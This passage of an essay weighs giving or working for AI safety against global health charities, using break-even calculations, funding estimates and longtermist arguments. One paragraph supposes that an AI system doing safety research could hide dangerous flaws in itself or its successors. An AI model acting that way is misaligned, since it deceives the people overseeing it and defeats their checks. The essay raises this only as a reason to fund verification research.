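The letter can lower the risk only if the US government helps develop the tools, the tools can detect a company that secretly carries on, and other countries, especially China, agree to use them. Developers then have to use the extra time to make AI safer. Soares thinks that the letter understates the danger and that security measures would be useless against AI systems that had begun to improve themselves rapidly.

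The letter made Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier defended acting on small probabilities, more optimistic about how the world will handle AI. He said his new estimates were guesses, based partly on other evidence from the previous two months.

### How neglected AI safety is

By one count, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, fewer than signed the letter. About 600 of them were technical workers and 500 were non-technical. In 2022 there were about 400, of whom 300 did technical research and 100 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical projects.

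The count covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so it misses many academics. It also relies on guesses about how much of some organisations' work was relevant. But even 80,000 Hours' broader figure of a few thousand people is similar to the staff of one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, which has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. The World Health Organization has over 8,000.

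In March, Hazell (2026) wrote in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that donors were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI safety. He expected the total to pass $1 billion soon and perhaps reach several billion. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has since committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests. According to Observer, this is Coefficient Giving's biggest grant for technical AI safety so far.

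AI safety is still a small field, but it's growing quickly. If Karl relies on the 2022 figures, he will greatly overestimate how much one more person or dollar adds.

### The money from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, valuing the company at a record $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that valuation, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Many employees also have shares to give away, and about half already take part in Anthropic's donation-matching programme.

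Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving, according to KSL. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects about $40 billion a year, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Both figures cover all causes, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), Anthropic says that much of its own safety research will stay inside the company, and has suggested that its fund might help people whose jobs AI affects.

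Most of the money won't arrive immediately, because many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The historian Benjamin Soskis also points out that few technology executives who promised to give away their fortunes have done so.

The shares could also lose most of their value first. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked several people how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One said that Claude had estimated 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. Such a crash would hurt AI safety funders badly, since several have much of their wealth in AI. But it would probably mean that AI was advancing more slowly, so the money might be less urgently needed. A donor whose wealth doesn't depend on AI could be especially useful if share prices fell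 while AI remained dangerous.

### What grantmakers say is scarce

Money is useful only if somebody can find good ways to spend it. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. If they had to give away $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for about $17 million to $33 million. Besides choosing between applications, they help to design projects and look for people who could start new organisations, among other things.

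Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, said a shortage of grantmakers had limited its giving. But when his team looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. This suggests the field also needs people who can start and run projects.

Suppose every research project needs one researcher and $250,000 a year. If the field has 1,200 suitable researchers and $500 million, it can fund all of them and have $200 million left over. Another researcher then makes a new project possible, while another $1,000 adds nothing. But if there are 3,000 suitable researchers, the money runs out after 2,000 projects, and another $1,000 pays for about a day and a half of work on one more project.

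Real fields are less rigid than this, since money can also pay to train researchers or persuade them to leave other jobs. But if Hazell and Favaloro are right, AI safety is closer to the case with too few researchers. New money would then make a capable researcher, founder or grantmaker more valuable and each additional dollar less valuable.

### What $1,000 adds

A $1,000 gift is one part in 500,000 of spending on AI safety if donors spend $500 million a year, and one part in 5 million if they spend $5 billion. On the earlier assumptions about a problem of unknown difficulty, the gift's chance of making the difference is also about a tenth as large at the higher level of spending.

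The effect may be even smaller if Karl gives to a project that a large funder, such as Coefficient Giving, would have supported anyway. His $1,000 then frees $1,000 for the funder's next-best project. If the funder already has more money than its staff can spend well, the $1,000 may sit in a bank account until they find a good use for it.

A small gift can do more if it pays for something that large donors can't or won't fund. Anthropic's new fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving, according to Olson. A small gift now may also help someone start a project months before the new fortunes arrive. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and new projects, makes grants as small as $5,000. Karl could make a grant of that size himself if he knew someone who needed it.

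Finding and judging small funding opportunities is much easier for a specialist than for an ordinary donor. If Karl works in AI safety, he may notice that a capable colleague needs three months' rent to finish an important experiment. Ruth, a donor outside the field, probably wouldn't hear about it, and would have trouble judging the experiment's value if she did. She could give to a fund instead, but then she would depend on its grantmakers, who may already have more money than they have time to allocate.

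Small donations could also fund independent scrutiny of AI companies. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Redwood had the staff to do this partly because Coefficient Giving had given it $36 million. Stan points out that such work increasingly depends on the value of the companies it is meant to scrutinise. Donors outside the AI industry could make investigators less dependent on AI fortunes, but it would take 36,000 gifts of $1,000 to match Coefficient Giving's grant. Investigators also need access to a company's systems, and the company has to act on what they find.

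### When AI does some of the research

Safety researchers already use AI systems for some of their work. One commentator on the employees' letter was shocked by how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew, and thought that six more months of such research might determine how things turn out. This is only one person's impression, but it raises the question of how much another human researcher will add as the systems improve.

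Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 days, with 80 spent on programming and running experiments and 20 on deciding what to test and checking the results. If AI makes the programming and experiments ten times faster, they take 8 days and the whole project takes 28, so the researcher can complete about three and a half times as many projects. But if everyone else in the field gets the same help, the researcher's share of the total work doesn't change. With logarithmic returns, one more researcher therefore adds about as much to the chance of success as before.

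If AI systems could do entire projects without people, Karl's share of the work would shrink as companies ran more copies of them. Money might then become more useful again, since a donor could pay for computing power instead of finding another researcher. Karl's earlier work might also lose much of its value. If he spends a year on a problem that an AI system could solve in a week two years later, his work would matter only if someone needed the answer before then.

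Before developers hand safety research over to an AI system, they need to know whether it might hide dangerous flaws in itself or its successors. They can't find this out just by asking that system. So research on how to check AI systems' work may be worth more now, even though much other research may soon take little effort.

AI also speeds up the development of more powerful AI. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. If AI speeds up safety research by the same amount, safety researchers will get more done but have less time to do it.

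### When help makes things worse

So far, Karl's work has either helped or achieved nothing. But it could also increase the risk, and a donation from 2017 shows how hard it can be to tell.

That year, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit through their foundation. According to Forbes India, OpenAI said at the time that it was intensely focused on safety. The couple gave the money before it was obvious that such companies would be profitable, and neither they nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI.

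On a favourable reading, their support made an organisation that would have built advanced AI anyway more likely to take safety seriously. A less favourable reading is that they gave money and respectability to a young organisation that became one of the main competitors in a dangerous race. That organisation, OpenAI, also helped to create another competitor, Anthropic, whose seven founders had all worked there.

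Which reading is right depends on what OpenAI would have done without the money, which nobody can test. If other donors would have given it $30 million, the grant probably did little to speed up AI. But then it also did little for safety, unless Tuna and Moskovitz influenced OpenAI in ways that other donors would not have. Their critics can't blame the grant for the race if OpenAI would have grown just as quickly without it.

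The same uncertainty affects other kinds of safety work. Anthropic's founders wanted to put safety first, but they believed that leading on safety required building advanced models, which adds to the competition. A training method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, but also a better product that earns money to develop a more powerful system.

Suppose Karl is 60% sure that a project will lower the risk, and thinks it will otherwise raise the risk by the same amount. Like the voter who is only 60% sure which candidate is better, he should count only a fifth of the benefit he hopes for. If the possible harm is instead one and a half times the possible benefit, the expected value is zero.

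Karl can reduce this danger by choosing work that does little to make AI systems more capable or profitable. Redwood doesn't sell an AI model, so donating to it is less likely to speed up the race than donating to an AI company. But even an investigation could backfire if it reassured a company enough to release a system that was still dangerous.

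## Comparing AI risk with poverty

GiveWell can tell Ruth roughly what it costs to save a life, but nobody can give Karl a similar estimate for AI safety. He can still work out what AI safety spending would have to achieve to do as much good as Ruth's gift, and then judge how likely that is.

### The break-even point

Suppose a health charity saves one life for $5,000. Preventing extinction would save 8 billion lives, counting only people now alive, so a $5,000 gift to AI safety also saves one life on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 8 billion.

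A billion dollars is 200,000 gifts of this size. AI safety therefore matches the health charity if $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by 200,000 in 8 billion, or 0.0025 percentage points. A 10% risk would have to fall to 9.9975%. If saving a life costs c dollars, the necessary reduction per $1 billion is:

1 billion ÷ (c × 8 billion) = 1 ÷ 8c

If health charities can save a life for $15,000, AI safety work would need to reduce the risk by one in 120,000, or about 0.0008 percentage points, to match them. This threshold falls as health charities run out of cheap ways to save lives.

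The formula doesn't include the total risk, so the required reduction is the same whether someone puts the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. But that reduction is one part in 400 of a 1% risk and only one part in 20,000 of a 50% risk, so someone who holds the higher estimate may find it easier to believe the reduction is achievable.

Other assumptions move the threshold a long way in both directions.

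| Assumption | Reduction needed per $1 billion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| $5,000 saves a life | 0.0025 |
| $15,000 saves a life | 0.0008 |
| 40% chance that the work does equal harm | 0.0125 |
| Half of the risk is a loss of power that kills nobody | 0.005 |
| The work also prevents some smaller disasters | 0.0021 |
| Count years of life instead of lives | 0.0046 |
| Count one more generation of 8 billion | 0.00125 |
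| Count 100 trillion future lives | 0.0000002 |

If Karl is again only 60% sure that the work helps, he should count just a fifth of the benefit, so the reduction he hopes for has to be five times as large.

Many estimates of AI risk also include outcomes in which humans permanently lose power but everyone survives. If those outcomes make up half the risk, the reduction in total risk has to be twice as large to save the same number of lives. Most people would also give some weight to preventing the loss of power, so doubling the required reduction is probably too strict.

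Safety work might also prevent disasters short of extinction. Suppose that whenever it takes one percentage point off the chance of extinction, it also takes two points off the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Each point off the chance of extinction then saves an expected 96 million lives instead of 80 million. Smaller disasters can also be worth preventing for their own sake. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* assumes a 40% chance of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people, and that $25 billion would lower that chance to 39.6%. This works out to $1,250 per life saved, although the $25 billion is only a guess carried over from work on pandemics.

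Counting years of life favours Ruth, because her charity saves young children and extinction would kill people of all ages. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) subtracted the world's average age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5, so each person would lose 32.5 years, or 260 billion years in total for 8 billion people. A child whom Ruth saves might gain 60 years. Lewis calls his subtraction naive, and it understates the loss, since people who have reached 38 can expect to live beyond 70.5. But if the catastrophe is decades away, people alive today will have lived many of those years before it comes.

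Counting future generations makes by far the biggest difference. The table's figure of 100 trillion lives is the most restrictive estimate in *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), and assumes 10 billion lives a century for a million years. Using this estimate makes the threshold 12,500 times lower.

However, this assumes that saving a child today doesn't change how many people live later. If each child saved has as many descendants in every later generation as the average person now alive, then counting future people multiplies the value of Ruth's and Karl's gifts by the same amount, and the threshold stays at 0.0025. If population instead settles at whatever size the Earth can support, Ruth's gift has no such lasting effect. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden examine how a change in today's population affects later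 ones, and point out that recovery from a disaster depends on how many children people choose to have, so extinction may not be the only catastrophe with permanent effects.

### What safety spending might achieve

Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, so they offer a deliberately cautious guess. They assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and think $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. That is a reduction of at least 0.001 percentage points.

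If we count only people now alive, that is 80,000 lives, or one for every $12,500. Ruth's charity would do two and a half times as much good as AI safety if it saves a life for $5,000, but slightly less if it saves one for $15,000. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the median in a survey of AI researchers that Greaves and MacAskill cite, the same $1 billion would save one life for every $250.

They also made their guess when the only major foundation focusing on AI safety spent less than $30 million a year on it. Another $1 billion doubles a field's total funding more than four times if the field has received $50 million, but only once if it has received $1 billion. If returns are logarithmic, the money does less than a quarter as much good in the second case.

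*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* is more optimistic, estimating that saving a present life costs $375 through work on AI risk and $4,500 through global health. For the $375 figure to hold, $1 billion spent on AI risk would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.033 percentage points.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones makes a much less favourable assumption. He starts with a 1% chance of extinction over about ten years and supposes that spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's US GDP would remove a quarter of the original 1% risk. Since US GDP is about $29 trillion, the first $1 billion would lower the risk by about 0.000012 percentage points.

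| Estimate | Reduction per $1 billion (percentage points) | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, main case | 0.000012 | About $1 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill, cautious guess | 0.001 | $12,500 |
| Health charity's break-even point | 0.0025 | $5,000 |
| *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* | 0.033 | $375 |

The highest estimate is nearly 3,000 times the lowest, and the break-even point lies between them. None of the estimates comes from measuring what safety work has achieved. A trial of its effect on existential risk would need many worlds, some with the work and some without. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* considers testing for more modest effects, such as whether lobbying leads to new laws, but there are usually too few cases to learn much. Training fellowships are an exception, because researchers could combine the results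 of several intakes. Even so, few organisations working on existential risk have done any randomised testing.

A favourable answer is easy to produce by choosing the assumptions. In the earlier example of a problem of unknown difficulty, Karl's $5,000 had about one chance in 1.8 million of making the difference. If the problem would otherwise have a 1% chance of causing extinction, his gift lowers that chance by one in 180 million, which is 44 times the reduction he needs. But nearly all of that advantage comes from assuming the problem might cost as little as $100 million to solve.

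Estimates for careers are just as fragile. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026) estimates that an early-career researcher's work is worth as much as donating a few million dollars a year to GiveWell's charities. At $3 million a year and $5,000 a life, the researcher would have to save an expected 600 lives a year, by lowering the chance of extinction by one in 13 million annually. The post presents this result only as an illustration of what a set of sceptical assumptions implies. A commenter on the post thinks nobody should start such a career without a theory of how safety work has done harm and how to avoid doing more.

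### What governments should pay

Jones thinks the United States should spend a great deal on AI risk, even though, on his assumptions, saving a life that way costs about 200 times as much as through Ruth's charity. US agencies value an American life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the country gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people.

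In his main case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations, but was zero in a third of them. None of these results gives any weight to future generations.

The main result looks too high, though. Ten years at 15.8% of GDP would cost each American about $134,000. In the model, this lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch is probably because the formula includes the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If it included the cost of all ten years and the other assumptions stayed the same, even the first dollar would be worth spending only if the initial risk were above roughly 2.4%. Many AI researchers think it is, so his broader conclusion could still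 be right.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks. They don't want democratic governments to base this spending on the interests of future generations, because that reasoning would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

But a programme that is worth funding for the US government can still be a poor choice for Ruth. If the government values a life at $10 million, it should probably fund a programme that saves one for $1 million. Ruth could save 200 lives by spending the same money elsewhere.

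### Kaufman's change of mind

One reason to work on poverty rather than AI risk is that people working on poverty can find out whether they are succeeding. Jeff Kaufman made this argument in a 2015 talk, which he quotes and criticises in *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* (2022). He placed existential risks on a continuum. At one end were risks like asteroids, which scientists understood fairly well and governments were already paying to track, so another person would add little. At the other end was AI, which few people were working on, but nobody could tell whether their work was helping.

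He was thinking mainly of researchers who tried to prove theorems about safe AI. They might prove the theorems and win the respect of other mathematicians, but if they had chosen the wrong theorems, they would get no sign of it. A malaria charity, by contrast, can count how many children got their medicine and how many fell ill.

By 2022, Kaufman thought he had been mostly wrong. He had lost faith in governments, partly because of their response to the pandemic and partly because each country gains only some of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe. AI safety researchers had also begun to do more experiments. And he had missed that when nobody knows which work would help, finding out can be valuable.

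He still didn't advise donors to move their money from poverty to existential risk, because he thought the best existential risk projects were short of people rather than money. But he thought someone leaving a job they had taken to earn money for donations would probably do more good by working on existential risk, depending on how well the work suited them. His original objection still partly holds, since an experiment on today's systems gives only weak feedback about whether a method will prevent a catastrophe.

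### The case for putting AI first

The people behind 80,000 Hours worried about global poverty before they turned to AI, and many of them began giving at least a tenth of their income to health charities. The organisation now ranks AI risks first, partly because AI might do much of the work of improving AI, and so cause changes as large as the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time. 80,000 Hours reports that experts give this argument a 40–60% chance of being broadly correct. It also thinks people will probably solve poverty and disease eventually if civilisation survives, whereas an existential catastrophe would end that progress for good.

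This gives Karl a reason to care about timing, but it doesn't help a child who catches malaria this year. The ranking depends heavily on future generations. 80,000 Hours calculates that there will be a million more of them if humanity lasts another 100 million years, with one generation a century. A small chance of protecting them all can then outweigh a large benefit to one generation.

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future, which they take to start about 100 years from now, matter most. They accept that these effects are usually harder to predict, and that in some decisions the expected effects fade so quickly that the near future matters more. But extinction is permanent, and rule by an AI system or a dictator could be too. If we can make such an outcome slightly less likely now, the benefit could last as long as civilisation does.

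They compare AI safety with mosquito nets, which they assume save a life for $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Their main estimate of the number of future lives is a trillion trillion, because humanity might settle other planets or create conscious digital beings. On that estimate, $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving a trillion lives. On their restrictive estimate of 100 trillion future lives, it does as much good as saving 100. They estimate that spending on pandemics or further asteroid tracking would do less good than nets on the restrictive estimate. AI safety is therefore the only one of their examples of new spending that does more good than nets on every estimate.

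The calculation also assumes that preventing people from existing is bad. Some philosophers think that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, in which case it may not be bad if future people are never born. Greaves and MacAskill reply that many AI catastrophes wouldn't stop future people from existing. If an AI system or a dictator took over, there could still be a huge population, and preventing the takeover would make those lives better. They concede that their argument fails for someone who discounts future welfare even modestly just because it is in the future.

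*Against longtermism* objects that someone could use the same reasoning to defeat any charitable cause by adjusting the numbers. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the complaint that their figures are arbitrary. They describe someone who expects 100 trillion future lives, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and thinks $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk. On these beliefs, spending $100 on AI safety saves 0.001 lives, and spending it on bed nets saves 25 times as many. They consider this combination of beliefs unreasonable, but they have no measurement to refute it, and a sceptic could also reject their estimate of how many people will live in the future.

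### How long would the gain last?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think the world is very dangerous should usually expect less from preventing one catastrophe. In the simplest model in his paper *High risk, low reward*, every century has the same value, v, and the same chance of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, this century and all later ones are together worth v/r on average. At a risk of 20%, that is only five centuries' worth of value.

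Suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk. It raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is:

f × r × v/r = f × v

If humanity faces the same risk of extinction every century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Removing all of it is worth one century. The size of the risk cancels out because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the future we can expect if we survive. So if other dangers will probably end humanity soon anyway, surviving AI gains much less than it seems to.

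If each century contains 10 billion lives, five centuries contain 50 billion, so $1 billion now has to lower the risk by 0.0004 percentage points to break even. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious guess of 0.001 percentage points is still two and a half times that, so Karl's gift would do more good than Ruth's, but not billions of times more.

Thorstad then tests two assumptions that could support the larger claim. The first is that later centuries are more valuable than this one, which would make survival worth more. But even if their value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth only four and a half times as much as the present century. The second is that an intervention lowers the risk by a tenth in every future century. If the value of each century stays constant, that is worth about half as much as the present century.

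The claim is much stronger if humanity is in a dangerous period that will soon end. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century after that. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 16 centuries. (Thorstad writes 160 in the text, but his table and formula give 16.) If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth less than half a century. He compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger will last a weekend, but if it will last a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

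Thorstad sees little reason to expect the risk to fall so far so soon. People might become wiser and cooperate more, but even if all countries united, a government that had been responsible for 5% of the world's population would have only 20 times as many people to protect, which he thinks is much too small a change. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but new technology could create dangers faster than this spending could remove them.

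Thorstad deliberately leaves out a possibility that matters a great deal to Karl: advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for example by helping one authority to control all the other risks. If it did, getting safely through the development of AI could be worth far more than one century. If AI makes bioweapons and wars harder to prevent, it could be worth less. Thorstad's model therefore shows that it is hard to assume both a large risk and a long future, but not that AI safety has a low value.

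### Dividing a shared budget

Suppose Karl concludes that AI risk is the more important problem. Whether a community should spend everything on it, or even whether Karl should give it his next dollar, still depends on how much each cause already receives.

Let A be the budget for AI safety and P the budget for poverty. With logarithmic returns, each cause does an amount of good equal to its importance times its tractability, times the logarithm of its budget. Suppose importance times tractability is three times as high for AI. The total good is then:

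3 ln A + ln P

An extra dollar adds 3/A if it goes to AI and 1/P if it goes to poverty. If these differ, the community can do more good by moving a dollar from the lower to the higher, so the best split makes them equal:

3/A = 1/P, so A = 3P

With $1 billion to spend, the community should give $750 million to AI safety and $250 million to poverty. In general, each cause's share should be proportional to its importance times its tractability. Neglectedness is not included because it depends on how much funding each cause gets, which is what we are trying to choose.

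One small donor should do something quite different.

| Current budgets | Good done by another dollar for AI, compared with poverty |
|---|---|
| AI $500 million, poverty $500 million | 3 times as much |
| AI $750 million, poverty $250 million | The same |
| AI $900 million, poverty $100 million | A third as much |

If AI safety has $900 million, Karl should give his whole $5,000 to poverty, even though he thinks AI is the more important problem. Splitting it 3:1 in favour of AI safety would send most of his money where it does a third as much good. His gift is one part in 20,000 of the poverty budget, so his last dollar does almost as much good there as his first. If both budgets are $500 million and Ruth accepts the same assumptions, she should give everything to AI safety.

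A large foundation can't follow this advice with its whole budget, because that much money would give the neglected cause more than its share. Small donors can cause the same problem if they all respond to the same shortage without telling one another. To avoid this, they could give through a common fund or check the totals as the money arrives.

The rule also depends on logarithmic returns, which suit a field of research better than cash transfers. Suppose health charities can always save another life for $5,000, while AI safety currently saves one for $2,500 on a budget of $500 million. The community should increase the AI budget to $1 billion, where saving another life also costs $5,000, and give the rest to health. If the cost per life in health rises to $15,000, the AI budget should grow to $3 billion instead.

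Greaves and Tarsney point out a similar limit on the case for longtermism in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. The standard arguments show at most that the world should spend more on the far future than it does now. They don't show that it should spend nearly all its resources this way, since the best opportunities may run out before that much is spent.

### Skills

A donation can do the same good whoever gives it, but the good done by a year of work depends on who does it. Even if another year of work on AI safety would do three times as much good as a year on poverty for an average worker, someone who would be average at AI safety but five times as effective as average on poverty should still choose to work on poverty.

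A community also has to consider who else could fill each post. Suppose Karl would do 12 units of good in AI safety or 13 in health, while Ruth would do 3 in AI safety or 8 in health. Both would do more good in health, but if the community needs one person in each field, it gets 20 units by sending Karl to AI safety and Ruth to health, and only 16 the other way round. Karl should therefore take the AI job, even though he would do slightly more good in health.

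People can also work on one cause and give to the other. If Karl has rare skills that AI safety needs, and the field has more money than it can spend well, he could do safety research and donate part of his salary to Ruth's charity.

### Splitting under moral uncertainty

Ruth and Karl may agree about all the facts and still be unsure how much future people matter. Suppose Karl is 70% confident that only people now alive should count, and 30% confident that the 100 trillion should count equally. If a life is worth the same on both views, he could multiply the lives at stake on each view by its probability, as he does with any other uncertainty. The second view would then settle his decision even if he thought it only 1% likely to be right, because it puts 12,500 times as many lives at stake.

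Some people think this gives too much influence to the view with the biggest numbers. It also assumes that the two views measure value on a common scale, and it isn't clear what would determine the exchange rate between them. Karl could instead split his $5,000 between the views in proportion to his confidence in each. If the first view favours health charities and the second favours AI safety, he would give $3,500 to health charities and $1,500 to AI safety.

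This reason to split doesn't come from wanting to be sure of making a difference. But it applies more naturally to a community, whose members hold different views and have to share a budget, than to Karl alone. If he thinks a fair compromise would give health 70% of the community's money, and health already gets 90%, giving all $5,000 to AI safety would bring the total closer to that compromise.
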